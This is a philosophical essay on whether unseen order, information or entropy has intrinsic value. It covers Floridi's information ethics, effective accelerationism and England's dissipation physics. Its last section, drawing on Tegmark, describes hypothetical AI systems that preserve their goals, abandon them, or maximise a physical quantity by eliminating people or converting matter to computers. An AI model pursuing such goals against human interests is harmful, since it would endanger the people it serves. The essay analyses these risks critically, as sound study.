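Defenders of value without minds often cite the philosopher Richard Routley's 1973 case, in which the last man alive destroys living nature. In Hurka's version, the last human being can set off a bomb that will end all life forever, or leave the plants and animals as they are. Many people think there is a strong duty not to set it off, although there would be no reason to hold back if all value were in human minds. Hurka also imagines that we could start life on Mars and let it evolve, without sacrificing anything ourselves. If only human minds mattered, we would have no reason to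 do that either.

These cases suggest that human minds are not all that matters, but they don't isolate order. The bomb would kill animals that enjoy their lives, and it would prevent new minds from evolving. Even a forest without animals is alive, and some people value life whether or not it is intricate. To test whether order is good in itself, we need a case where order is the only thing present that might be valuable.

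The following example is an illustrative variant of Routley's. An astronaut is dying alone on a lifeless planet. She knows from her instruments that a sealed cave beneath her contains thousands of crystals of many minerals that have grown through one another over a million years. Nobody will ever see the cave. She could press a button that would shake the crystals into gravel. Does she have any reason not to?

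Sidgwick would say no, and it seems Moore would have agreed in 1912. In 1903, Moore would have said she had a slight reason if the cave was more beautiful than the gravel. Nozick's theory also gives her a reason, because the crystals would have more organic unity than the gravel.

Most people would probably mind much less about the cave than about the forest. If so, their reaction to the last man case is mostly about life and very little about order. Some people would still be reluctant to press the button, but they may be judging the astronaut rather than the cave, because destroying something for no reason seems wanton. We can remove that influence by supposing that an earthquake crushes the cave instead. Hurka points out that events nobody chose can still be good or bad, though not right or wrong. Anyone who thinks the cave's order is good in itself should therefore think the earthquake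 makes the universe slightly worse.

### Picturing what nobody sees

Anyone who judges the cave will probably picture it first, and this may distort the judgement. The cave is completely dark, so a reader who imagines glittering crystals has added light and a viewer, and may prefer the crystals to the gravel because they would be nicer to look at. The same could happen with Moore's worlds, especially as he describes the filth as everything that is most disgusting "to us". If people would prefer the crystals just as often whether or not unseen order had value, their preference would be no evidence that it does.

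The defender can answer that how we form a judgement differs from what the judgement is about. A woman writing her will may picture her grandchildren living in her house after her death. She has to be alive to picture them, but she is judging a situation in which she is dead. Similarly, we can use a mental picture to judge a cave that nobody sees. Chisholm's later version of the isolation test works the same way, since the person contemplating a state is not part of it.

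This is a good answer to anyone who says we can't make sense of an unseen world, but it doesn't show that our judgements about such a world are reliable. The defender might cite Heathwood's warning that explaining intuitions away can discredit all of them. But intuitions about pain are different, because the experience we imagine when we judge that a stranger's pain is bad is part of what we are judging, whereas when we judge the cave we imagine an experience we were supposed to leave out.

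We can reduce the influence of mental pictures by choosing order that nobody could picture. Suppose two blocks of black rock look exactly alike. In one, microscopic impurities are scattered at random. In the other, their positions follow a rule that would take a computer years to work through, with no known shortcut. Nobody will ever examine either block, and an earthquake is about to destroy one of them. Vidal and Delahaye's theory implies that we should hope the patterned block survives, because it has far more logical depth.

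Hardly anyone would care which block survived. Anyone who did would have a better intuition than Moore's, because imagined beauty couldn't explain it. Those who don't care about the blocks but wanted to save the crystals have some reason to suspect that they wanted to save them because of how they would look.

Order might have no value by itself but still make a whole that contains it better. Moore warned in 1912 that people often confuse improving a whole in this way with being good in itself. Suppose one visitor explores the crystal cave while another explores a perfect hologram of it, believing it is real, and both enjoy themselves equally. Many people would think the first visitor has the better experience, because she is in touch with something real and intricate.

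## Is the destruction of any structure an evil?

According to the most inclusive theory in this debate, everything that exists has some worth of its own, so destroying it is to that extent an evil. On this view, it would be a loss if an earthquake crushed an unseen cave of crystals or a heap of gravel, though someone who would mind the first would probably not mind the second.

### From Wiener to Floridi

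Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), linked good and evil to entropy before anyone proposed that theory. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he treated information as a measure of order and entropy as a measure of disorder. He compared the universe's drift towards disorder to evil as Saint Augustine understood it, a lack of something rather than a hostile power.

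Living things resist the drift toward disorder for a while. Wiener called people "patterns that perpetuate themselves". A person's pattern persists while its atoms are replaced, as a whirlpool persists while water flows through it. Floridi (2008) quotes Wiener's phrase in *Information Ethics* and holds a very similar view.

Wiener used "entropy" in the physicist's sense, and he seems to have valued order mostly for what it allows people to do. His principles of justice begin with each person's liberty to develop human abilities fully. A reader could accept nearly all of this and still think low entropy has only instrumental value.

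Floridi, who wanted a foundation for computer ethics, proposes the more inclusive theory in *On the Intrinsic Value of Information Objects and the Infosphere*. He starts from the idea of an information object, which is a package of data and the ways it can behave. His example is a chess pawn. Players who lose a pawn can use a cork instead, because only the pawn's colour, its position and a few rules about how it moves matter to the game. He thinks we can describe anything this way, including a person, a rock or a customer record, and he calls the whole system of such objects the infosphere.

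Every information object, he argues, has some intrinsic worth just because it is one. The worth may be tiny, and other considerations can override it. He uses "entropy" for the destruction, pollution or depletion of information objects, and states four laws about it:

1. We ought not to cause entropy in the infosphere.
2. We ought to prevent entropy in the infosphere.
3. We ought to remove entropy from the infosphere.
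4. We ought to protect, extend, improve and enrich the infosphere.

On this theory, only actions and processes can be evil. They are evil when they damage other things, whether or not anyone intends the damage, so the earthquake counts as evil. An object can at worst be worthless, and only logically impossible objects, such as round squares, are worthless. Floridi accepts that a world in which nothing ever changed would contain no evil. But it would also lack goods such as music, and his fourth law requires more than the absence of evil.

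### What the new meaning of "entropy" gains and loses

Floridi uses "entropy" as a metaphysical term that means "Non-Being, or Nothingness". Readers have often taken it to mean thermodynamic entropy, which he expressly denies, and it is also distinct from Shannon's measure of uncertainty.

His entropy and the physicist's can move in opposite directions. Suppose someone overwrites a disk full of unknown random bits with zeros. The disk's physical entropy falls slightly, as it does when someone turns a jumbled row of coins to all heads. But his metaphysical entropy apparently rises, because an information object is gone.

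The new meaning avoids the worst results of thermoethics, such as ranking a bucket of ice above a library. Floridi says he is not recommending an "impossible and ridiculous struggle against thermodynamics".

But he also gives up entropy's appeal as a standard, which is that physicists can measure it. Non-being has no units, and no law of physics describes how it changes.

His definition also includes value. He describes depletion as a marked reduction in the "quantity, content, quality and value" of information objects. If a loss of value is part of what "entropy" means, then entropy is bad by definition, and we would have to know what is valuable before we could tell whether entropy had risen.

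### Mary, and the body of Hector

Floridi has two main arguments for extending respect to everything. The first relies on levels of abstraction, which are choices about which features of a thing to take into account. At one level, Mary is a particular woman. If we take fewer features into account, she is a human being, then an animal, then a living thing, then a physical body and, at the most abstract level, an information object.

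Kant held that only free and rational beings have intrinsic worth. Suppose Mary was born brain-dead and will never be free or rational. A follower of Kant could say that we owe her no respect, but then anyone could take her organs without raising a moral question. He could say instead that she deserves respect because it is logically possible for her to be free, but that is also true of a chicken. She is not potentially free, because the damage is permanent. She would have been free under normal circumstances, but this explains only why she would have deserved respect in those circumstances.

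Floridi concludes that Mary's remaining worth must come from a feature she still has. While she is alive, it can come from being a living organism. After her death, he says, her corpse still deserves a little respect, and the only feature left to explain this is that it is an information object. He cites the *Iliad*, in which Apollo protests when Achilles abuses Hector's dead body.

The argument shows that rationality can't be the only source of worth, unless we are willing to treat Mary as a supply of organs. The step from the living body to the corpse is much weaker. A roasted ox is as much an information object as Hector's body, but Apollo doesn't object to roasting oxen. People mind what happens to Hector's body because it was Hector's and because his parents are grieving for him. A defender can say that the ox deserves a little respect too, and that Hector's body deserves more for other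 reasons. But those other reasons would then be enough to explain the example, so it would give no evidence that being an information object adds any worth.

The second argument starts from the environmental philosopher Paul Taylor's view that a thing has intrinsic value if and only if we can benefit or harm it and its flourishing is good. Plants pass this test, but rocks don't. Floridi objects that the test includes companies and political parties, which can also flourish, but would exclude the giant Buddha statues of Bamiyan and God, if God exists. He thinks drawing the line at life is arbitrary. He therefore replaces "benefit or harm" with "enhance or damage", and "its flourishing is good" with "its existence is good", so that everything that exists passes.

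The second replacement assumes what he needs to prove, since the dispute is about whether a rock's mere existence is good. The first is also doubtful. Drought is bad for a fern whatever anyone thinks, because a plant's way of living provides a standard for what harms it, but a rock provides no such standard. If a sculptor splits a block of marble, whether she has damaged or enhanced it depends on what people want from marble. So there may be a good reason to draw a line between plants and rocks, even if it is hard to say on which side software and companies belong.

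### Himma and Brey

Himma (2004), in *There's something about Mary*, assesses these arguments in detail and judges that they are insufficient and that their conclusion is implausible by the standard of ordinary intuitions.

Floridi responds to a similar appeal to what people normally value by saying that this is a question for sociology, not ethics. People once denied that slaves and women had full worth, and they were wrong. This is a fair warning against settling ethics by popular opinion. But his own argument about Mary relies on ordinary intuitions, because he rejects the harshest answer for clashing with them. He should therefore also give weight to the ordinary intuition that gravel has no moral worth.

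In *Do We Have Moral Duties Towards Information Objects?*, Brey (2008) criticizes the theory more sympathetically. He agrees that respect should extend beyond human beings, even to some lifeless things, but argues that a thing can deserve respect without having intrinsic value. We respect a stranger's property for the stranger's sake. We may respect a rock formation because it matters to people now or later, and a painting because it matters to humanity. He suggests rebuilding the theory on this basis, so that information objects would deserve respect because of their actual or potential value to others.

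Floridi replies that Brey has his reasoning backwards. He says he meant that things deserve respect because they have intrinsic value, and he calls the reverse inference, from deserving respect to having intrinsic value, "simply untenable". But he wrote in his earlier paper that a thing is subject to moral respect "if and only if" it has intrinsic value, which allows the inference he now rejects. He could say that he meant respect for a thing's own sake, but then the respect people show to rocks and old statues supports his theory only if they respect those things for their own sake, which Brey doubts.

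Floridi also tries to shift the burden of proof. He says we should treat everything as intrinsically valuable until someone shows that it isn't, because we need reasons to start hating things but not to start loving them. This would be more convincing if respecting things never required us to give anything up. But any value large enough to affect a decision will sometimes require that, and whoever has to give something up can reasonably ask why.

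Brey's other main objection is that the theory values everything equally, so that a human being and a vat of toxic waste have the same standing as information objects. Floridi answers that all things can have some worth without having equal worth, just as all physical things take up space without being the same size. Environmental ethics values all life but sometimes requires culling, and Floridi's theory can likewise require destruction.

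He is right that the theory doesn't give people and waste equal worth. But we can measure two objects and find that one is bigger because extension comes in amounts, and he hasn't specified any way in which being an information object does. He describes the minimal worth as something that all valuable things share and that "can be reduced no further". People are worth more than waste because they are alive, free and rational, the features that earlier theories already used to rank them.

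Brey also doubts that information objects exist independently of observers. We can read a tree's age from its rings only because we have the concepts of a tree, a ring and a year, which a Martian might lack. Floridi replies that information objects are structures in the world, and that describing water by its chemistry doesn't make it a matter of opinion that water is H₂O. This seems a reasonable answer about structure, but it doesn't settle questions of worth, because he also says that a level of abstraction is right only relative to the purpose for which we adopt it. The level at which gravel and people look alike may be a poor choice for deciding what deserves protection.

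### Capurro on who does the valuing

Capurro (2008), in *On Floridi's Metaphysical Foundation of Information Ecology*, argues that things acquire value through our dealings with one another, as diamonds do in a market, and that value is not a property of the things themselves. People are different because they do the valuing. Like Kant, he distinguishes the value of things from the dignity of persons, which has no price.

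Floridi replies that when we value something, we may be recognising a value that was already there. He asks readers whether they would be worthless if nobody valued them. In a rejoinder on his website, Capurro answers that people are not things, and that it makes no sense to speak of value without someone who values.

The example of the unvalued person is a good objection to the view that all worth depends on other people's opinions. But it doesn't show that gravel has worth, because an unvalued person still cares about her own life and nothing matters to gravel. Capurro's reply isn't decisive either. He needs an argument for his claim that there is no value without a valuer, since defenders of unseen beauty deny it.

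He also objects that the four laws are impossible to follow. In 2007, people sent nearly 97 billion emails a day, over 40 billion of them spam, and someone has to delete the spam. Communication and memory both depend on selection, and every life ends in death, so he does not see how we could "prevent" entropy. Floridi replies that this confuses his entropy with Shannon's. This reply answers only part of the objection, since deleting an email destroys an information object even if Shannon's entropy is irrelevant. Floridi's better reply is that the duty not to destroy can be overridden, and in the earlier paper he calls it "just too silly" to say that destroying an old copy of a database is a moral crime.

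These replies rest on Floridi's openly stated view that goodness and being are two sides of the same thing. He finds this view in Plato and Spinoza, and uses it to answer Hume's point about "is" and "ought". If everything that exists is already good to some degree, he isn't deriving values from bare facts. The position is consistent, but it is a premise about value, and Floridi gives readers who don't share it little reason to adopt it. He admits that he could be mistaken even though Plato held the same view.

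### Three files on a failing disk

Suppose a failing disk holds the only copies of three files, each a million bits long. One is the only surviving word list of a dead language, one is a computer virus, and one is a string of random bits. There is time to save only one.

Almost everyone would save the word list, though the three files have the same minimal worth as information objects. Floridi would probably say we should also consider other levels, at which the word list matters to scholars and to the descendants of the language's speakers. This gives the right result, but only because the list is valuable to people, as Brey would expect.

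Suppose the virus is active on a network and will wipe a thousand files unless someone deletes it. Deleting it destroys one object and saves a thousand, so the deletion is right according to the theory. Viruses are therefore not the simple counterexample that Capurro took them to be.

Suppose instead that the virus will wipe ten files and make a million copies of itself. The infosphere would then contain more objects than before. Under an early version of the fourth law, which Capurro quotes, we should increase the quantity, quality and variety of information. We could discount identical copies for their lack of variety, but some viruses scramble their code differently each time they spread, so the copies may vary. We would then have to object that the copies are of low quality, and the theory gives no way to measure quality.

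If someone overwrites the random file with a million new random bits, one information object disappears and another of the same kind replaces it. The same is true whenever anything breaks. A smashed vase leaves forty shards, each an information object. To call this a loss, we need a reason to think that one vase is better than forty shards.

Floridi tests his view with two worlds that differ in only one way. In our world, someone has destroyed a unique database, and on "twin earth" it is intact. He thinks twin earth is very slightly better because it is "ontologically richer". The comparison is well chosen because it holds everyone's welfare fixed. But the disk in our world now holds zeros or noise, which exist as much as the database did. Twin earth is richer only if a database counts for more than noise. If we change the example so that the lost file was random data nobody would ever read,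 it is hard to see any difference in value between the worlds.

So the theory can't rank these losses without a further standard, such as usefulness to people or logical depth, and that standard would determine how much each loss matters.

### Information that does something

A recent proposal tries to supply a standard by grounding value in "complex specified information", which is an arrangement that is very improbable, fits an independent specification, and performs a function. A gene qualifies because few sequences of its length would produce a working protein. The shape of a stone in a garden doesn't qualify because nothing depends on the stone having that exact shape, even though no other stone has quite the same one.

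In 1973, the chemist Leslie Orgel used the term "specified complexity" to distinguish living things from crystals, which are orderly but simple, and from random mixtures of polymers, which are complex but fit no specification. The mathematician and philosopher William Dembski later developed the idea into an argument for intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause best explains some features of life. Most biologists reject that argument. The new proposal is not about how life arose, so its account of value could be right even if Dembski is wrong.

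Requiring an independent specification improves on using improbability alone. Every five-card poker hand is equally improbable, at one in about 2.6 million, but the rules single out the four royal flushes before anyone deals. Similarly, the need for a working protein singles out certain genes, whether or not anyone admires them. The standard also ranks the word list above the random file, which has no function.

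Defenders argue that such information is a kind of value because, like knowledge, goodness and beauty, it can be correct or incorrect, is rare among the possibilities, and comes in degrees. For example, a heart that doesn't pump is malfunctioning, and there are far more ways to be dead than alive. But safe-cracking has the same three features. There are right and wrong ways to do it, very few combinations open the safe, and some people are better at it than others.

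The comparison with a heart makes the argument look stronger than it is, because people usually want hearts to work. A landmine that fails to explode is also malfunctioning, but few people would think that makes the world worse. The virus on the failing disk is improbable, precisely specified and very good at its function, so by this standard it may well be as worth saving as the word list. To explain why we should save the word list instead, we have to ask whom each file would help or harm.

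## Does the direction of physical change tell us what to aim at?

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, looks for guidance in the direction of physical change rather than in any particular arrangement of matter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* dates the movement's launch to a May 2022 tweet by the pseudonymous "Beff Jezos". Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) identifies him as Verdon, co-founder of the chip company Extropic, and quotes his claim that accelerationists are building "the conduit for the thermodynamic god that created us". Accelerationists argue that physics favours the growth of life and intelligence, and that people should therefore speed up that growth.

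### From dissipation to the "will of the universe"

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a post in Jezos's newsletter, sets out the argument. It starts from "dissipative adaptation", the physicist Jeremy England's idea about matter continually driven by an outside source of energy. In the accelerationists' version, matter rearranges itself to extract energy from its surroundings, and the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into more entropy. They say this explains why living things replicate, since more organisms use up free energy faster, and they treat evolution as a special case of this principle.

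They then extend the principle to minds and societies. Intelligence helps living things find resources, so they expect the process to favour intelligence too. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, and capitalism as a form of intelligence that steers resources towards the ones that are useful to civilisation as a whole. The accelerationists conclude that we should follow the "will of the universe" and help this process along instead of slowing it down. They favour free markets, light regulation of AI and expansion beyond the solar system, and they have no particular loyalty to biological life.

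*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* (2026) makes a similar argument. It asks whether people should halt the growth of computing because of the strain it puts on the biosphere. Its answer is "an unequivocal no", on the grounds that the growth of systems is among the "innate, physical imperatives of the universe".

England's physics may not support this argument's claim about which futures are more likely. Even if it does, it may not follow that we should help bring those futures about.

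### England's inequality

England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, worked out how much entropy a change must produce if it is to be hard to undo. He started from a rule about exact paths through microstates. At temperature T, a path that releases heat Q is more likely than the same path run backwards by a factor of e^(Q/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant. Averaging over all the paths from one macrostate to another gives an inequality:

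Q/T + ΔS ≥ k ln(1/p)

Here Q is the average heat released to the surroundings, ΔS is the change in the system's own entropy, and p is the probability that the system would return to its earlier macrostate in the same length of time. The left side is the total entropy that the change produces. If p is one in a million, ln(1/p) is about 13.8, so the change must produce at least 13.8k of entropy. At body temperature, if the system's own entropy doesn't change, the system must release at least 6 × 10^-20 joules of heat.

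England applied this to *E. coli*, a bacterium that can divide every twenty minutes. To reverse a division, one of the two cells would have to fall apart into the food it came from. He estimated the odds of this from how slowly the bonds in proteins break. A typical bond takes about 600 years to break, and the cell has about 1.6 billion of them. The least heat the bacterium could release is roughly 85 kT per bond. It actually releases about 220 kT per bond, less than three times the minimum.

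England's inequality sets a minimum on the entropy a change produces. It doesn't imply that changes that would produce more entropy are more likely to happen. Burning a dry log would produce a lot of entropy, and smoke and ash never turn back into a log, but the log can lie in a fireplace for years if nobody lights it.

England's comparison of RNA with DNA even suggests that the need to dissipate energy can hold a replicator back. He estimates that a self-copying RNA molecule that doubles in number every hour must release at least 7 kilocalories per mole, and the reaction that forms it releases about 10. Because DNA is far more durable, by his figures it would have to release at least 16 to copy itself as fast, which is more than the same reaction releases.

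Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, accepts the general inequality but objects to this use of it. If each member of a population copied itself at a fixed rate and also turned back into its ingredients at a fixed rate, the inequality implies that the minimum entropy produced in making each copy would grow with ln n, where n is the population size. No molecule can meet a requirement that grows without limit, so no real replicator behaves like this. A replicator can break down into waste products at a fixed rate, but that is a separate process, and its speed sets no universal limit on the heat of copying.

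If Kolchinsky is right, there is reason to doubt the figures for RNA and DNA but not the inequality. *Biology and nonequilibrium* (2015) derives the inequality another way and calls the physical ideas behind it serious.

England also points out that self-replication happens only relative to an observer. Atoms in a bacterium obey the same laws as atoms in its food, and we can count copies only after someone has decided which microstates contain one bacterium and which contain two. Replication therefore also depends on coarse-graining, which makes it harder to see replication as a goal of the universe.

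### Does more dissipation make a future more likely?

The accelerationists' claim about favoured futures relies on a later result. Perunov, Marsland and England (2014), in *Statistical Physics of Adaptation*, compare two outcomes, A and B, that a driven system might reach from the same starting point in the same time. In slightly simplified notation, they find that

ln(P_A/P_B) = ln(Ω_A/Ω_B) + ln(R_A/R_B) + (Ψ_A − Ψ_B) − (Φ_A − Φ_B)

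P is the probability of reaching an outcome, and Ω measures how many microstates the outcome contains. R is the probability of going back along the likely paths, which is higher when there are fewer barriers. Ψ is the average heat released on the way to the outcome, in units of kT, and Φ corrects for how much that heat varies from path to path.

The word "exponentially" comes from this formula. If A releases 10 units more heat than B and the other terms are equal, A is about 22,000 (e^10) times as likely.

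But the other terms need not be equal. Suppose that A releases 10 units more heat than B, and that the two outcomes are equally likely, with the same number of microstates and the same Φ. The formula then implies that A is 22,000 times less likely than B to reverse. The extra heat makes A harder to undo but no more likely to happen. We can't tell from the formula alone which of these cases we are in.

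Perunov and his colleagues acknowledge this difficulty. They say that to use the exact version of their formula, we would have to know the rates of all the transitions the system can make, and in that case we could just simulate the system. They still argue that, among outcomes that are equally large and equally easy to reach, driven matter should tend to end up in those that form through unusually reliable absorption and dissipation of energy.

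Even this tendency has exceptions. According to *Thermodynamics and the Origin of Life* (2022), the theory implies that a path that absorbs energy is more likely than its reversal, but not necessarily more likely than a different path. In Kachman, Owen and England's simulation of toy chemistry, the system absorbed a lot of energy and then settled into states that were worse at absorbing it.

### A tree, the Earth and Mercury

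A LessWrong post, *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, tests the accelerationists' reading on living things. Its example is a tree and its soil inside a force field that lets light and heat through but no matter. The tree turns sunlight into sugar and then burns the sugar, so nearly all the energy ends up as heat. Without the tree, the sunlight would warm the soil directly and become heat at about the same temperature. Both systems produce roughly the same entropy, so dissipation gives the one with a tree no clear advantage.

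The same is true of the Earth, which would absorb sunlight and radiate heat into space with or without life. Mercury is lifeless, but it receives about as much sunlight in total as the Earth does because it is much closer to the Sun, though smaller. A forest may absorb a little more light than pale sand would, but dark rock would too.

The result assumes a system that keeps receiving usable energy from outside, as the Earth does from the Sun. As far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole has no such source, so the result doesn't apply to it. The critic adds that even if the odds favoured a living state in the very long run, a system might take far longer than the age of the universe to reach it.

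The critic finds no mistake in England's derivation but doubts that it predicts much about life. To find out whether silicon-based life could arise on a planet at 200 °C, for example, we would have to study the chemistry of silicon, and the formula would hardly shorten that work. Without such details, the theory amounts to saying that "life happens, unless it doesn't". This criticism seems fair to apply to the accelerationists' reading, which extends the result to companies and markets even though nobody has calculated the formula's terms for a company.

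### Likely, inevitable or good?

Even if physics showed that the universe favours growing, energy-hungry civilisations, the accelerationists would still need a reason to think that what the universe favours is good. This is Hume's point about "is" and "ought". The LessWrong post notes that nature once seemed to favour the death of many infants, and people were right to resist.

The second law itself can't supply the reason, because every possible future obeys it. Entropy will rise if people develop AI quickly, if they develop it slowly and if they destroy themselves in a nuclear war. Even the amount of entropy produced may not differ much, since sunlight will go on warming the Earth in all these futures.

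Dissipative adaptation makes some futures more probable than others. A defender can answer that it therefore does rank them, but the ranking is only by probability. "Ought" sometimes means "probably will", as in "the train ought to be here by noon", and in that sense we may well be able to learn from physics what ought to happen. It doesn't follow that the train's arrival would be good, since it might be carrying an invading army.

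Some defenders try to connect the two meanings through culture. Cultures that promote growth tend to outlast those that don't, so over time people come to value growth. This may partly explain why people hold their values, but it doesn't show that those values are right, since conquest can also help a culture spread.

If the outcome is inevitable, it will happen whether or not anyone follows the advice to help. The LessWrong post illustrates this with someone thrown out of an aeroplane, who can't choose whether to obey the law of gravity. If the outcome isn't inevitable, people can choose whether to bring it about, and the accelerationists still have to explain why they should.

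There are two good replies to the first half of this objection. First, an outcome can be inevitable because people will work for it. A small fire may be certain to be put out, but only because firefighters will come and do it. Second, the outcome may be inevitable while its timing is not, so people can bring it about sooner. But neither reply gives us a reason to aim at the outcome. Firefighters put out a fire to save lives and property, and they would be just as right to try if they were likely to fail. Similarly, if a galaxy full of intelligent life is coming anyway, we need a reason to think it would be better for it to come sooner, and physics doesn't provide one.

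### Turning the Sun into a black hole

If the best future is literally the one that turns the most free energy into entropy, a civilisation should make black holes.

The totals in *What is the entropy of the universe?* (Frampton, Hsu and colleagues, 2008) imply an entropy of about 10^57 k for an ordinary star and about 10^77 k for a black hole left behind by a star. Other estimates put the Sun nearer 10^58 k, and the standard formula gives about 10^77 k for a black hole of exactly the Sun's mass. Compressing the Sun into a black hole would therefore multiply its entropy by at least 10^19.

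The Sun isn't heavy enough to collapse into a black hole by itself, so under the rule a sufficiently advanced civilisation should make it collapse. Suppose instead that the civilisation captured all the light the Sun gives off in ten billion years, used it to run cities and computers, and released the waste heat at the temperature of deep space. By a rough calculation, this would produce about 3 × 10^66 k of entropy. The black hole, which would have nobody in it, would produce about thirty billion times as much.

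By this standard, dropping the Sun into a large existing black hole would be better still. A black hole's entropy is proportional to the square of its mass, so one with ten million times the Sun's mass would gain about 2 × 10^84 k by absorbing the Sun.

The LessWrong post makes a similar comparison with bacteria. England's figures imply that growing a kilogram of *E. coli* (dry weight) produces about 10^27 k of entropy in heat. Throwing a kilogram of anything into a black hole of the Sun's mass produces about 10^47 k. Growing more bacteria doesn't close the gap, because they need more food, and that food could go into the black hole too. One commenter on the post compares praising a civilisation for the energy it uses to judging programmers by how many lines of code they write.

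Frampton and colleagues point out that if black holes obey ordinary quantum mechanics, an observer who could track the exact state of everything would find no more entropy in a black hole than in the star that formed it. The larger figure applies to observers like us, who can't tell most of those states apart. This doesn't help the accelerationists, because for an observer who tracks everything, the total entropy of the universe never rises, so they would have nothing to accelerate.

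Supporters of thermoethics draw the opposite conclusion and want people to save free energy. Both camps accept the second law, so measuring entropy could not settle which is right.

Evolution doesn't settle what to aim at either. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) notes that a firm that does the same work with less energy will beat its rivals, and that living things also need to use energy efficiently. But *Biology and nonequilibrium* concludes from England's result that a replicator that gives off more heat has the potential to grow faster. Competition can favor efficiency in some conditions and fast growth in others. *E. coli* seems to be both efficient and fast-growing, giving off less than three times the minimum heat for its growth rate.

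### Valuing life and its growth

The accelerationists could take the better position that life and intelligence are good and that more of them would be better. They could then use physics to describe how life spreads, without having to use it to show that life should spread. *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* already suggests this position in places. It calls life and intelligence a "very special state of matter" that we should maintain, and it refers to turning free energy into "utility" as well as into entropy.

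On this reading, the black hole is not a problem, because it contains no life. In a comment below the same post, a reader imagines a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because it is the "will of the universe" that her body should feed younger living things. A defender of this reading can reply that we should cure her, because we want living people to flourish and don't want to let every natural process run its course.

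It also seems closer to what many supporters believe. In The Atlas Society's *Objectively Speaking with Gill Verdon Transcript*, from 2025, the host introduced Verdon by describing e/acc's aims without reference to entropy, saying that it promotes rapid, unregulated progress "to maximize human potential and economic growth".

However, this reading makes the physics much less important. Anyone can ask whether more life is always better, and whether fast, unregulated technology is the best way to get it. For example, the accelerationists argue for free markets using a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, which links how fast a population's average fitness rises to how much fitness varies within it. Suppose half of a population leave two offspring each and the other half leave four, so the average is three. If the offspring take after their parents, two-thirds of the next generation will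 be of the faster-breeding type, and the average will rise to about 3.3. Without the variation, it would have stayed at three. The calculation is the same for food crops and viruses. Variation helps whatever spreads fastest to take over, which may or may not be what we want.

*Where Is This All Heading?* (2024), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, takes this criticism further. It shares the accelerationists' interest in how statistical physics explains living systems, but denies that arranging matter into lower-entropy states is an end in itself. In its example, AI systems might one day rearrange the whole solar system into a single intricate crystal. Although this would be an extremely improbable state of matter, it's hard to see what the point would be. The essay adds that what counts as useful work depends on who is asking.

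The essay also compares the spread of AI with a phase transition, such as water freezing. Hot iron goes through another kind of phase transition when it cools far enough. Its atoms line up and it can become a magnet, but the general laws of magnetism don't determine which way its north pole will point, and a weak magnet nearby may be enough to set the direction. Similarly, physics might make some great change in civilisation unavoidable but leave open many versions of it, some much better for people than others, and "accelerate" doesn't tell us which version to aim for.

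The accelerationists themselves seem to care whether future intelligences are conscious. They tell readers not to worry about "zombie" intelligences, meaning highly capable systems with no conscious experience, because conscious ones will have a thermodynamic and evolutionary advantage. They don't show this, and unconscious machines might turn out to need fewer resources to run. But only someone who thinks consciousness matters would need that reassurance. A person who valued only the capture of free energy would have no reason to prefer a galaxy of conscious beings to a galaxy of unconscious machines that captured just as much.

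## What would a machine do with a physical quantity as its goal?

People who follow the "will of the universe" can stop when that would lead to something awful, but a machine whose only goal was to maximise a physical quantity would have no reason to stop. Imagining such a machine is therefore a good way to check whether anyone really wants that quantity maximised. The physicist Max Tegmark has argued that physical quantities may be the only goals sure to keep making sense to a machine as it learns more.

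### Souls and particles

Tegmark's *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) starts from a standard argument about advanced AI. A machine with almost any goal has reason to improve its hardware, software and understanding of the world. It also has reason to keep its goal, because a future version with a different goal would be less likely to achieve the present one. Some researchers therefore hoped that a machine that began by protecting people would go on protecting them, however intelligent it became.

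Tegmark objects that a better understanding of the world can undermine a goal. Suppose programmers tell a machine to maximise the number of people whose souls go to heaven. At first it encourages compassion and church attendance. Then it develops a complete scientific account of the human mind and discovers that souls don't exist. Tegmark thinks any goal based on our current understanding could fail in the same way, including "maximise the meaningfulness of human life".

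The machine's next step depends on how the programmers wrote its goal. If the machine counts zero souls in heaven whatever it does, the goal is still defined, but it ranks all actions equally and so is no more useful than an undefined goal. If the machine slightly doubts its discovery, it may keep filling churches in case it is wrong. If its program has to look up something that the new theory doesn't contain, there may be no score at all, in which case the goal is undefined.

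Tegmark also worries that a machine might understand its goal perfectly and still abandon it. Evolution shaped people to pass on their genes, yet people use contraceptives. In *Friendly AI*, Tegmark (2017) imagines ants that build a highly intelligent robot to help them with their anthills, and asks whether the robot would do this forever. Giving a machine a physical goal doesn't prevent this problem, since it could abandon a goal about entropy just as it could abandon one about anthills.

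Physical goals might avoid the problem with souls, though. Tegmark says that goals expressed purely in physical terms, such as particle arrangements, energy or entropy, are the only ones we can currently program that are "guaranteed to remain truly well-defined". But he sees no reason to expect a machine with such a goal to keep people alive. He thinks people exist by accident and are not the best solution to any precisely stated physics problem, so the machine could probably score higher by using our atoms for something else. He concludes that nobody has yet found a final goal for the universe that seems both definable and desirable.

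### What the candidates would favour

Tegmark lists several quantities that we could probably define rigorously. The table describes what a machine might do if it maximised each one without limit.

| Quantity | Why it might appeal | What might score highest |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | Closed systems tend to increase it anyway | Black holes, or a uniform universe where nothing happens |
| Share of matter in human form | People are valuable | As many human bodies as possible, conscious or not |
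| The machine's ability to predict the future | Knowledge is valuable | A world with nothing unpredictable in it |
| Computing capacity | Intelligence is valuable | Matter turned into processors, whatever they compute |
| Causal entropy | Freedom of action is valuable | As many possible futures as possible, good or bad |
| Integrated information | Consciousness is valuable | Perhaps huge grids of simple components |

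Each quantity goes along with something good in ordinary life, but the machine could increase the quantity without producing the good thing. For example, someone who wants to predict the temperature in her house can study meteorology or buy a thermostat to keep it steady. Similarly, a machine whose goal was to predict the future could study people or get rid of them, and getting rid of them would probably make its predictions more accurate.

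The share of matter in human form is the only candidate that refers to people, but a body in a permanent coma counts as much as any other. Tegmark's entry reads "humans or E-Coli", and physics gives no reason to prefer humans to the bacteria.

Maximizing computing capacity could also be a dangerous goal, even though computers can do useful work. Tegmark's 2017 example is a machine whose only goal is to play the board game Go as well as possible. It has reason to turn the whole solar system into a computer, regardless of who lives there. A machine whose goal was computing capacity itself would have the same reason, without needing to play Go.

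### A force towards more possible futures

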